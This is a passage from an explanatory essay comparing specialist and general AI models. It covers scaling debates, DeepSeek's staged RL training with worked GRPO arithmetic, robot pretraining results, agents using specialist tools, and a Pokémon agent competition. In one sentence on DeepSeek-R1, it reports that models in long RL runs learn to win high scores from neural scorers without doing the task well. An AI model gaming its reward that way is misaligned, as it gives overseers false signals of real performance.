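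The essayist Gwern thought these comparisons missed the point. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, first published in 2020, he accepted that GPT-3 did not hold the record on every task. He was more impressed that it could learn a new task from a few examples, although OpenAI had not designed it to. He called this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

Gwern's explanation is that a large network contains many partial solutions, which compete during training. Memorising sums works well at first, but internet text contains too many different sums to memorise, and eventually the simplest solution that predicts them all is arithmetic itself. In the same way, the text contains so many kinds of small task that learning a general method for picking up tasks becomes simpler than learning each one. He sees a similar pattern in RL. Agents trained on hundreds of levels of a video game learned those levels individually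 and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to handle levels they had never seen.

He used such cases to argue for the scaling hypothesis, the idea that intelligence comes from applying simple networks and simple learning methods to varied experience at a very large scale. Error in predicting text had kept falling along the same curve from smaller models to GPT-3, so he expected larger models to improve further. He also noted that training GPT-3 took only about twice the compute that OpenAI estimated for AlphaGo Zero, which could only play Go.

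The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, replied that GPT-3 was "just a bigger GPT-2", that researchers already knew language models contained a great deal of knowledge, and that fine-tuning already extracted it well, even with small datasets. In the discussion that followed, nostalgebraist used the graphs of performance against model size to argue that on WiC, MultiRC, ReCoRD and most of the reading-comprehension tests, the gains from prompting had nearly levelled off by 175 billion weights, while prompting still did worse than fine-tuning. Results on other tasks, such as translation, looked more promising. nostalgebraist concluded that a smooth fall in prediction error didn't guarantee steady progress on any particular job, and that people who wanted a practical tool would always prefer fine-tuning.

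One commenter answered that OpenAI had set out to learn how prompting changes with model size, and that a method can be important before it is the best available. The commenter also pointed to sudden improvements, such as in arithmetic, where performance stayed almost flat up to 6.7 billion weights and then rose quickly. Performance on WiC, also flat so far, might do the same at a larger size. Several of the other jumps looked to nostalgebraist like noise in graphs with too few data points.

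Another 2020 paper, *It's Not Just Size That Matters: Small Language Models Are Also Few-Shot Learners*, supported fine-tuning on small datasets. It compared GPT-3 on SuperGLUE with much smaller models trained on 32 labelled examples per task, plus up to 20,000 unlabelled ones. It concluded that small models can also learn from a few labelled examples, so developers did not need to build anything the size of GPT-3, although they had to train the smaller model separately for each task.

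Later practice has matched Gwern's forecast better than the prediction that users would always prefer fine-tuning. Most of the working agents that Pan and colleagues studied rely on prompting, although their underlying models, unlike GPT-3, had already been fine-tuned and trained with RL. In a 2021 follow-up, *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist complained that almost everyone was either too impressed by scaling or not impressed enough.

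### A theorem in favour of generalists

In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) expressed the case for broad training mathematically. He treats a model as a way of grouping situations, so a model that predicts the same text whether a patient is ill or injured groups those two situations together.

Let $W$ be the situation, $C$ the text so far, $Y$ the next token and $e(W)$ the group that the model puts the situation in. The lowest prediction loss that this grouping allows is

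$$L^* = H(Y \mid C, W) + I(Y; W \mid C, e(W)).$$

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even with exact information about the situation. The second is the excess loss from treating different situations alike. It is zero only when the model distinguishes any two situations that call for different predictions somewhere in its training data.

The "generalist advantage" theorem applies this to a model that trains on an equal mixture of several tasks. For a fixed grouping, the excess loss on the mixture is the average of the excess losses on the separate tasks. None of these losses can be negative, so if their average is zero, each of them is zero. A generalist with zero excess loss on the mixture therefore matches every specialist on the specialist's own task. It also beats any specialist on other tasks that depend on a distinction the specialist has dropped.

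Suppose a specialist in motor claims never learned to tell illness from injury. Suppose also that each makes up 10% of health insurance cases, and that the next token is "pay" for one and "refuse" for the other. The theorem then implies that the specialist's excess loss on health claims is at least 0.2 bits per decision, because it faces one bit of avoidable uncertainty in at least a fifth of cases.

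The argument depends mostly on the assumption of zero excess loss, which no real model is known to meet. A small average can hide a large loss on one task. With 1,000 tasks, an average excess of 0.001 bits could mean zero on 999 of them and a full bit on the last, which roughly halves the probability that the model gives to the right token. That last task could easily be an insurer's. Dalla Riva also shows that if training favours simple groupings, it drops the distinctions that help prediction least. In broad data, these may include the fine points of one firm's contracts.

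The theorem also assumes that the model makes the best possible use of each grouping. A real model might distinguish illness from injury when it answers medical questions but ignore the difference when it settles a claim. Dalla Riva calls the resulting loss the decoding gap and leaves open how large it is for real models. He also does not prove that ordinary training reaches the optimum, or that a lower prediction loss means better decisions. On the specialist's own task, the theorem shows only that a generalist can match the specialist, so it gives an insurer that handles only windscreen claims no reason to prefer a generalist.

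Dalla Riva's experiments with very small models show how much depends on what the broad data contains. He trained models on program code and tested whether they found correctly bracketed code more predictable than code with scrambled brackets. When he removed all brackets from the training code, the models showed no preference, with a score of −0.002. The score rose to 0.46 when a tenth of the training code kept its brackets, and to 0.78 when all of it did. Nobody had labelled any code as correct or incorrect, so the results support Jang's claim that models pick up useful distinctions without direct training on them. They also support Reed's point that models can't learn what the data leaves out. According to another of Dalla Riva's results, no prompt can supply a distinction that the weights don't contain.

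### What Jang's argument leaves open

Igor Mordatch, one of the inventors of the Decision Transformer, commented on a draft of Jang's essay that many attempts to make large models do what people want had relied on RL. Jang answered that developers could label a model's outputs by how well they met the aim, train the model on the labelled outputs, and then ask it for good behaviour.

Since 2021, developers have done much of what Mordatch described by scaling up RL on top of pretrained models, and DeepSeek-R1 is a well-known result. Jang's argument doesn't rule this out, because the difficulties he describes are greatest for a policy with no prior training. Suppose a task takes ten steps, each with ten options, only one of which is right. A policy that chooses at random succeeds once in ten billion attempts, so RL has almost nothing to reinforce. A pretrained model that gets each step right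 80% of the time succeeds in about 11% of attempts, so 1,000 attempts give RL more than a hundred successes to learn from.

RL can also correct the error that asking introduces when a high reward depends on luck. An agent that tries action B in the earlier example gets many zeros and an occasional 10, and training on those rewards moves it towards A.

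## The case for combining the two

Reed argued that skill comes from practice. Jang argued that practice teaches very little to a policy that rarely succeeds by chance. Supporters of combining the two routes accept both points. In their view, pretraining produces a model that reads the question, knows something about the subject and sometimes answers correctly. Training on the task then builds skill from that starting point by making correct answers much more common.

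A developer can combine the two approaches in several ways. An insurer could take one pretrained model and train it further on claims. It could train separate specialists for motor, health and travel insurance from the same pretrained model and then merge them. It could also keep the specialists separate and have a general agent use them as tools.

### Training in stages: DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes in unusual detail how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained one model in stages. The company started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights and had learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. Those pages contained a lot of mathematics and code. Some contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned indirectly from models that had already had task training.

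DeepSeek first applied RL to the base model with no fine-tuning in between, and called the result R1-Zero. The model received a question and a short instruction to write out its reasoning before the answer. A program compared the final answer with the correct one, or ran the model's code on a set of tests. The model also earned a reward for marking where its reasoning ended and its answer began, but the quality of the reasoning didn't affect the reward. DeepSeek didn't use a neural network to score answers because models in long RL runs find ways to get high scores from such networks without doing the task well.

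Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. But it was awkward to use because it mixed Chinese and English in the same answer and often ignored instructions about format.

To make a usable product, DeepSeek built R1 in four stages after pretraining. It first fine-tuned the model on a few thousand worked solutions in a readable, conversational style. It then used RL on questions with checkable answers, with an added reward for staying in one language. For the third stage, DeepSeek had that model answer many questions several times and kept the correct answers. It fine-tuned on about 600,000 of these, along with 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general work. The last stage was RL on a mixture of checkable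 questions and general requests, with neural networks scoring the responses to the general ones. DeepSeek used those scores for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, to limit how much the model could learn to exploit them.

The table gives percentage scores after each stage. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions, AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers, and Aider-Polyglot tests code editing.

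| Test | R1-Zero | First fine-tuning | First RL | Second fine-tuning | Second RL (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |

R1-Zero was already nearly as good at the AIME as R1, the finished model, so the extra stages mostly improved other abilities. They may also have weakened some of its mathematics, since R1 scored 78.8% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad where R1-Zero had scored 88.1%.

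The low AIME score after the first fine-tuning points to a risk in training a model to imitate examples. DeepSeek attributes the score to the small number of examples. DeepSeek also suggests that solutions written by people can limit a model, because people tend to leave out the checking and backtracking that led them to the answer.

### One GRPO update

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of RL it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Policy-gradient methods subtract an expected reward from the actual reward. PPO, which OpenAI used for its Dota agent, trains a second network to estimate this expected reward. For a language model, the second network is usually about as large as the model itself. The expected reward is also hard to estimate halfway through a long answer, since the model may still correct an earlier mistake.

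GRPO doesn't need the second network. The model answers each question several times, and the average reward of the group serves as the estimate. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose the insurer trains a model on the claim for 24,000 yuan from the first section, where the correct payment is 7,000. The model answers eight times, and two of the answers arrive at 7,000. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. The advantages are then

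$$\frac{1 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx +1.73 \quad \text{(right)}, \qquad \frac{0 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx -0.58 \quad \text{(wrong)}.$$

Training changes the weights to raise

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\bigl(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\bigr) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. At the start of the update, $\rho_i$ is 1, and the first term simply pushes up the probability of the two right answers and pushes down the probability of the six wrong ones. The clip removes any gain from raising a right answer's probability beyond $1+\varepsilon$ times its old value. DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10 in R1's first RL stage, which is a loose limit. The last term is a penalty for moving too far from a reference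 copy of the model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and $\beta$, which DeepSeek set to 0.001, determines the size of the penalty.

Both right answers get +1.73, whatever reasoning led to them. The waiting period doesn't apply to accidents, so a model that overlooked it would also arrive at 7,000, and training would reinforce the oversight. The insurer would need to include illness claims in the training data so that the same oversight produced a wrong answer.

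If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. The same happens if all eight are right. With a success rate of $p$, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one right answer is

$$1 - (1-p)^8.$$

The chance is 90% at $p = 25\%$ but 0.8% at $p = 0.1\%$, where about 124 of every 125 groups are useless. Larger groups help, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with many more answers per question than they use with other methods, because each answer's advantage depends entirely on the others. But at 0.1% the developer would need groups of nearly 700 to have an even chance of at least one success, and DeepSeek used groups of 16.

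The pretrained start matters a great deal because GRPO can't directly reinforce a solution that the model never produces, although practice on easier questions may bring harder ones within reach. DeepSeek's explanation is that V3-Base was trained on so much reasoning that it could already produce plausible solutions, from which RL could pick out the good ones. If so, it is unclear how much of R1's ability RL created and how much it only made reliable.

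Combining the two also requires a fast, reliable way to score the model's outputs. DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering for R1 because each solution took too long to test, and R1 was only slightly better at it than V3. DeepSeek had no reliable way to score writing, so it used human-labelled examples and short RL runs.

### What pretraining adds to a single-task robot

DeepSeek's training stages all start from the same pretrained model, so they can't show what would have happened without pretraining. Robotics allows a more direct comparison because a network with no pretraining can learn one household task from a few hundred demonstrations. The Toyota Research Institute made this comparison in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025).

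The institute pretrained a network on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations, drawn from more than 500 of its own tasks and from public data. The network takes camera images, the robot's position and a written instruction, and outputs the robot's next movements. The researchers then fine-tuned it on each test task and compared it with a network of the same design trained only on that task. Both learned by imitating demonstrations, without reinforcement learning.

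The researchers ran 1,800 trials on real robots, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. In simulation, they ran 200 trials for most combinations. The people judging the real trials didn't know which policy they were watching, and the policies ran in random order from matching starting positions. These precautions are rare in robotics and make the results easier to trust.

On tasks that were in the pretraining data, the fine-tuned network did better overall than the single-task ones. In simulation, its lead was statistically significant on 3 of 16 tasks under normal conditions and on 10 of 16 when the researchers changed the conditions. So pretraining helped most when the test differed from the demonstrations. The fine-tuned network was significantly worse on one simulated task under each set of conditions. On one of these tasks, turning a cup upside down, the robot failed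 to move in 89 of 200 attempts.

The institute also designed five long real-world tasks that were not in the pretraining data, such as slicing an apple and fitting a bicycle's brake rotor. The fine-tuned network got significantly further than the single-task networks on four of them. The single-task network never succeeded at setting a breakfast table, and the fine-tuned network outperformed it with 15% of the demonstrations. Across five new tasks in simulation, the fine-tuned network needed less than 30% of the data to match the single-task networks.

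The researchers also tested the pretrained network with a written instruction and no fine-tuning, on tasks from its own pretraining data. It did about as well overall as the single-task networks in simulation and worse on real robots under normal conditions. It was not significantly better than them in any of eight real-world comparisons. This is fairly strong evidence for combining the two, because neither pretraining nor task training alone did as well as both together. However, the institute later found an error in how it had scaled the pretraining data, which may have hurt the network that wasn't fine-tuned. Its statistics also treat each trained network as fixed, so they don't account for variation between training runs.

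More pretraining data helped most when demonstrations of the new task were scarce. The researchers suggest that a smaller pretraining set might be enough when there are plenty of demonstrations. If the same pattern holds for insurance, pretraining would help most with claims on a type of cover introduced last month, and least with common claims such as cracked windscreens.

### Merging specialists into one model

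An insurer that fine-tunes a separate model for each type of cover has to maintain all of them and send each claim to the right one. DeepSeek avoided this problem in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) by training specialist models and then using them to train a general model.

DeepSeek trained all the specialists from one pretrained model. They covered writing, general questions and six other domains: mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, coding agents and search agents. Each specialist went through large-scale RL in its own domain and then generated worked answers for that domain. DeepSeek distilled the specialists into a final model by training it on their combined answers. DeepSeek reports that this model did only slightly worse than the specialists in their own domains and that further RL removed the difference. This RL mixed tasks from all the domains because a model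 trained on them one after another can lose its earlier skills.

Separate training lets the developer use different settings for each domain. DeepSeek found, for example, that training on mathematics often works better with a weak penalty for moving away from the reference model, or with none. For V3.2, DeepSeek also stopped dividing the advantage by the standard deviation in GRPO, which reduces the influence of questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. In the example of the eight answers, the advantages become +0.75 and −0.25.

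DeepSeek also trained an experimental version, V3.2-Speciale, on reasoning data alone. Its results suggest that a narrower model can still be better in its own area.

| Test | V3.2 score | V3.2 tokens per answer | Speciale score | Speciale tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT, February 2025 (mathematics) | 92.5% | 19,000 | 99.2% | 27,000 |
| Codeforces (programming, rating) | 2386 | 42,000 | 2701 | 77,000 |

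Some of this lead probably comes from length, because DeepSeek also relaxed the penalty for long answers. It kept the stricter penalty for the standard V3.2 to make it cheaper and faster to run. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of narrow training from that of longer answers.

For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company again trained separate experts with fine-tuning and then GRPO, but it merged them differently. V3.2 had learned from text that the specialists wrote. In V4's method, on-policy distillation, the general model writes its own answers, and the relevant specialist assigns its own probabilities to the tokens at each step. Training lowers

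$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_T(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the general model, $\pi_T$ is the specialist, $x$ is the text so far and $y$ is the next token. Suppose the general model gives "pay" and "refuse" a probability of 0.5 each, while a specialist in health claims gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The sum is then $0.5 \ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 \ln(0.5/0.1) \approx 0.51$, and it falls to zero as the general model's probabilities approach the specialist's.

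This method corrects the general model in situations its own mistakes lead to, which might never appear in a specialist's correct answers. It also gives feedback on every token, whereas GRPO gives one reward for a whole answer. But it trains the general model to imitate the specialist, including the specialist's errors.

*On-Policy Transition Distillation* (2026) describes a refinement of the merger that also matches how the two models' predictions change from layer to layer. This version gave the best overall results of the methods compared, across three base models and eight tests. Those experiments merged two or three domains at a time, so the claim that six or more specialists can be merged into one model with no loss rests mainly on DeepSeek's own reports.

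### The forecast that RL will become general

Even after a merger, someone has to build tasks and rewards for each specialist. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, predicted that this would stop being necessary for every new job. They compared RL in 2025, with its narrow training and brittle results, to language models before GPT-3. They expected RL across thousands of varied environments to produce agents that adapt quickly to entirely new jobs. (An environment is a simulated workplace with tasks and a way to score them.)

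Barnett and his co-authors work at Mechanize, a company that sells such environments, so they have a financial interest in the forecast. They set out their arithmetic clearly enough for others to check, however. They assumed that DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems and that a person would need five minutes for each:

$$600{,}000 \times 5 \text{ minutes} = 50{,}000 \text{ hours} \approx 6 \text{ years of continuous work}.$$

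The essay estimates that R1's RL took about $6 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. Matching the compute that leading companies then used for pretraining would take about $6 \times 10^{26}$, a thousand times more. If developers reused each task as often as DeepSeek did, they would need a thousand times as much task-time, or about 6,000 years. The essay rounds this to roughly 10,000 years and compares it to the total human effort that went into Windows Server 2008.

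The figure of 600,000 doesn't match DeepSeek's account of R1's RL training. It is roughly the number of worked answers used in the model's second round of fine-tuning. For RL, *DeepSeek-R1* lists about 80,000 reasoning questions, including 26,000 in mathematics. At five minutes each, 80,000 questions would take a person about nine months of continuous work, and a thousand times as many would take roughly 760 years. This correction makes the goal look closer, but five minutes is a guess, and agent tasks can take a person hours or days.

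Nobody could write that many tasks by hand, so Barnett and colleagues proposed replication training, in which a model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write a new program that behaves identically. The internet contains a great deal of software to copy, and a computer can compare the two programs' behaviour. Barnett and colleagues concede that good tests take considerable engineering effort and that programmers rarely need an exact copy. They also doubt that this training alone would teach management or planning outside software.

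DeepSeek-V3.2, released six months later, is a partial test of the forecast. For its general agent tasks, DeepSeek had an AI agent build the environments. The agent collected data on a subject such as travel, wrote tools to search it, and created a task and a program to check the answer. One example asks for a three-day trip that never repeats a city, hotel or restaurant and stays within a budget that depends on the hotel's price. Such a plan is hard to find but easy to check. DeepSeek kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, since GRPO can't learn from a group of attempts that all fail. That left 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks. Real coding and search tasks brought the total to about 85,000.

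*DeepSeek-V3.2* presents its results on unfamiliar tools as evidence that the training generalises. On Tool-Decathlon, a test whose tools did not appear in the RL training, V3.2 completed 35.2% of tasks, compared with 17.6% for the next-best open model in the comparison and 29.0% for GPT-5. But these models differ in pretraining and much else, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the environments. The training was also on a far smaller scale than the forecast's. Even if each of the 85,000 agent tasks took a person an hour, they would add up to about ten years of continuous work.

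A true "GPT-3 moment" would also require the agent to learn a new task from a few examples. R1 is discouraging here, because DeepSeek found that adding worked examples to its prompt consistently made its answers worse, and advised users to describe the problem directly instead. R1's RL covered a narrow range of tasks, so broader training could still give a better result.

### Specialists as tools

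Some specialist models are hard to merge into a language model. For example, models that read galaxy images or predict how RNA folds work with data that language models handle badly, and training a language model to replace them would be expensive. A general agent could run the specialist model instead. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this on four scientific tasks.

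Each agent worked in an isolated computer that held several published specialist models with short descriptions. It had to choose a specialist, prepare the data and write the code to run the model. The researchers varied how much the agent knew in advance, whether it wrote out and kept its reasoning, how firmly they prompted it to check its answer, how long it had (5, 10 or 20 minutes), and which of three Qwen models it used. They ran each of the 432 combinations five times per task, for 8,640 runs in all.

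They measured the share of the gap between the general model and the specialist that the agent closed:

$$\mathcal{G} = \frac{S - B}{R - B}$$

Here $B$ is the general model's score without tools, $R$ is the specialist's score when the researchers ran it themselves, and $S$ is the agent's score. A value of 0 means the agent scored the same as the general model without tools, and 1 means it matched the specialist. The scores in the table use a different scale for each task, and the agent's average includes only the runs it finished.

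| Task | General model alone | Specialist | Agent, average | Runs finished | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of galaxies from images (redshift) | −2.701 | 0.753 | −0.109 | 76% | 0.75 |
| Finding promoters, the switches for genes, in DNA | −0.030 | 0.746 | 0.625 | 89% | 0.84 |
| Folding of RNA | 0.000 | 0.735 | 0.628 | 62% | 0.85 |
| Astronomy questions | 0.967 | 0.671 | 0.685 | 95% | not defined |

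The DNA and RNA results are good evidence that a general agent can run a specialist model that it couldn't replace. The galaxy result is much weaker than the 75% figure makes it look. Guessing the average redshift for every galaxy would score 0 on that task, and the agents' mean score was slightly lower. The general model alone did so badly that this guess would close 78% of the gap. In the RNA task, the 85% average leaves out over a third of the runs, which never produced an answer. If those runs count as closing none of the gap, the average falls to about 53%.

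These averages include agents that received no advice about the specialist. In the main experiments, the amount of information in the prompt affected the results more than the time limit or the size of the general model. The fullest prompts named the specialist, explained how to load it and gave a recipe for the task. Better information also made the runs cheaper and shorter. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, however, the time limit mattered more, so the most useful change to make depends on the model. About 54% of the variation among serious attempts was between repeated runs of the same setup, so one successful demonstration is weak evidence that an agent is reliable.

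On the astronomy questions, the agents would have done better without the specialist, a smaller model called AstroSage-8B. The general model answered 96.7% correctly by itself, while AstroSage answered 67.1% correctly. Yet the agents used AstroSage in 99.8% of runs and averaged 68.5%, about 28 points below the general model alone. In three quarters of the runs, the prompt named AstroSage, which an agent could reasonably take as an instruction to use it. But almost all the agents whose prompts didn't mention AstroSage used it too.

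Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that the agents may assume a specialist is better than a general model, or may never test their own answers. Telling the agents to check their work barely changed how they checked it, and in about three quarters of runs they checked only the format. The researchers then added a tool that scored the agent's answer against the correct one. Agents used it readily, and scores rose on every task, though only slightly on astronomy.

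General models are improving quickly, so an insurer could easily end up in the same position with a fraud detector it trained several years ago. The insurer should test the agent on settled claims with and without the detector, and remove the detector if the agent does better alone.

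## Games: specialists against general models

Games are convenient for comparing specialists with general models, because both can play the same game and the result is rarely in dispute. Few competitions test both on the same tasks, but the PokéAgent Challenge, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, did so with more than 100 teams. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

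In the Pokémon video games, players collect creatures and use them in battles. The competition had a battling track, where agents fought each other, and a speedrunning track, where each agent played alone through the opening of Pokémon Emerald as quickly as it could.

### Ratings and baselines for the battles

Each player brings a team of six creatures. On every turn, both players choose at the same time from about nine actions, such as attacking or swapping creatures. Luck affects the outcome, and players learn about the opposing team only as the battle goes on. Entrants could compete under the rules of the first generation of Pokémon games, the ninth, or both. The ninth has far more creatures and moves. The organisers estimate up to $10^{564}$ battle positions under its rules and $10^{192}$ under the first generation's, compared with about $10^{170}$ positions in Go.

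The main rating came from a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every agent $i$ a strength $\lambda_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\lambda_i}}{e^{\lambda_i} + e^{\lambda_j}}.$$

If A beats B in 75% of games, A's strength is $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ higher than B's. If B also beats C 75% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A will beat C in 90% of games. The organisers chose the strengths that best fitted all the battles, then refitted them on random resamples to estimate how much they could vary by chance. The more familiar Elo rating changes after every game, which suits people whose skill varies but adds noise when the agents stay fixed. Bradley–Terry puts all agents on a single scale, so it can't represent agents like KataGo's attackers, which beat that superhuman program but lost to amateurs.

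The organisers supplied their own strong agents of both kinds. PokéChamp turns the battle into text and has a language model judge positions while a program searches a few turns ahead. *PokéChamp* (2025) estimates that the agent ranked between the top 30% and the top 10% of competitive human players. Metamon is a family of RL agents with up to 200 million weights. Its training data included about 4 million battles reconstructed from recordings of human play and 18 million battles between agents.

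*Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) points out that the public website Pokémon Showdown matches players of similar strength, so almost everyone wins about half their battles. The 49% win rate there of PokéLLMon, an earlier language-model agent, is therefore not evidence of human-level play. GXE, the estimated chance of beating a randomly chosen player, is a better measure. The best Metamon agent has a GXE against humans of 82% under first-generation rules and 71% under ninth-generation rules. This is strong play, but the organisers don't consider it superhuman.

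### Specialists won the battles

The final tournament had 16 places, eight for each set of rules. Teams that extended the organisers' RL agents took 13 of them. Porygon2AI took another with its own RL agent, which trained in a league like AlphaStar's. FoulPlay, a search program, took the other two. No agent that relied mainly on a language model qualified.

PA-Agent won the first-generation final by 50 battles to 28. Its developers started from Metamon and trained on human battles, then ran six rounds of battles between their own models. They cut the share of human data from 100% to 10% during training to reduce the influence of weak human decisions.

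FoulPlay won the ninth-generation final 50–14. It looks ten or more turns ahead along promising lines and works out hidden facts from the rules. For example, the order in which two creatures move limits how fast the opponent's creature can be. Its author, Patrick Mariglia, describes a hand-built search engine and a database of common teams, with no training. FoulPlay is still a specialist, so its win is evidence for building a system around one task, but it provides little evidence on whether training is the best way to do that.

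The 13 places also partly reflect what the organisers made freely available. Metamon was a ready-made starting point, and its training runs would have been expensive for most teams to repeat. Entrants could also have started from a language model, since PokéChamp was available too, but language-model agents often ran short of time and switched to simpler methods, or ran out of time and lost.

The organisers later added a ranking with almost unlimited time and tested newer models on it, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 from early 2026. They still describe the RL agents as far ahead. PokéChamp's harness raised the GXE of Gemma3-1B, a very small language model, from 29% to 53%, while Gemini 3 Flash reached 71% without a harness. These figures measure language models only against each other, so Gemini's 71% is not comparable to Metamon's 71% against people.

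Weaker language models often followed a small error with worse ones and lost battles they could still have won. Qwen models sometimes spent their turn recalculating damage and rechecking basic facts, such as whether water beats fire.

### The race to the first gym

In the speedrunning track, agents had to pass 15 milestones, the last of which was to defeat Roxanne, the game's first "gym leader". They received images of the screen and some facts about their creatures, such as their health, but no information about puzzles or moving obstacles. The game kept running while an agent computed its next action. Six of the 22 teams with valid entries finished.

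| Player | Method | Time to first gym |
|---|---|---|
| Top human speedrunner | | 18 min |
| Heatz (1st) | Scripts by a language model, then task training | 40 min 13 s |
| Hamburg PokéRunners (2nd) | RL | 1 h 14 min 43 s |
| Average human | | 1 h 22 min 5 s |
| Anthonys (3rd) | Language model with a harness | 1 h 29 min 17 s |
| Deepest (5th) | Language model with a harness | 2 h 4 min 29 s |
| Organisers' best baseline | Gemini 3 Flash with a harness | about 2 h 24 min |

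Both teams that trained networks beat the average human, and no pure language-model entry did. The Hamburg team used PPO, the same kind of RL as OpenAI's Dota agent, and rewarded only desirable events such as reaching new places and winning money. When they tried penalties, such as one for each step taken, the agent became too cautious to progress. They lacked the computing power for one large network, so they trained several small ones and switched between them during the run. Reusing what a network had learned in another part of the game helped only a little, mostly with basic walking.

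Language models without a harness made effectively no progress. They wandered, repeated failed actions, or got stuck in conversations. General-purpose coding harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex CLI also struggled, even with tools for reading the game and finding paths, because the agents lost track of where they were in the story.

The successful language-model teams therefore put a lot of task knowledge into software and prompts. Anthonys divided the route into seven phases and wrote a separate prompt for each. A conventional algorithm found the shortest path across the map, and fixed sequences of button presses got the agent out of problems in menus. Deepest gave its agent a guidebook with advice such as picking a creature with an advantage over Roxanne's. These teams didn't train any models, but they did much of the work of building a specialist.

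### How Scripted Policy Distillation works

Heatz, a one-person team, combined a language model with task-specific training in a method called Scripted Policy Distillation. The language model produces the early successes that reinforcement learning needs, which random button presses would almost never achieve.

1. The language model splits the journey into subgoals and writes a short program for each that checks whether the agent has reached it. A subgoal might be to enter the next town, with a program that checks the agent's location.
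2. For each subgoal, the model writes a script that chooses actions from the state of the game. The script can ask a small vision model about the screen. If it fails or runs out of time, the language model reads a summary of what happened and rewrites the script or the subgoal.
3. Once the scripts work reliably, neural networks learn to imitate their successful runs.
4. RL then improves the networks, with occasional help from the scripts.

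For the RL, Heatz used a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the total future reward $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. After a step that earns reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, standard DQN training lowers

$$\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)\right)^2.$$

The estimate for the current action moves towards the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times the estimated value of the best next action. Rewards at the end of a stretch of the game therefore gradually raise the values of the actions that led to them. Heatz put the scripts' successful runs into the training data so that the network would have such rewards to learn from. During practice, the script also chose the action 10% of the time at first, a share that fell to zero as training continued.

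The networks became faster than the scripts they had copied. They took less time to choose an action. They also found shorter routes, skipped unnecessary battles and moved through menus more quickly, although nobody had programmed those shortcuts.

In the Dota project, people designed the intermediate rewards. In Heatz's method, a language model wrote both the subgoals and the tests for reaching them, which removes some of the labour that makes specialists expensive. The general model writes and debugs code before the race, and the networks then play. In DeepSeek's approach, by contrast, the pretrained model itself receives the task training.

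Karten and colleagues suggest that using language models for planning and RL for refinement could also work outside games. One winning entry is limited evidence for this. The teams had different budgets and skills, and Heatz's result doesn't show how well the scripts would have done without RL. The method also needs a game that it can replay many times and subgoals that a program can check.

### Counting actions instead of minutes

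Deepest finished fifth by time but used the fewest actions, 649 to Heatz's 1,608. Deepest averaged about 11.5 seconds per action and Heatz about 1.5. With the same 649 actions, Deepest would have needed to average 3.7 seconds per action to match Heatz's time.

This comparison makes the general model look better, perhaps better than it is. The organisers counted each output of button presses as one action, however many buttons it contained, so an agent that sends a whole path at once can cover more ground per action. The comparison still suggests that much of Heatz's lead came from speed. An agent that controls a robot or bids in a live auction has to be fast. An insurance claim doesn't change while a model works on it, so an insurer would care more about the quality of each decision.

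The choice of general model also affected the time. With the organisers' harness, Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 2 hours 24 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes in different runs.

### Playing whole games

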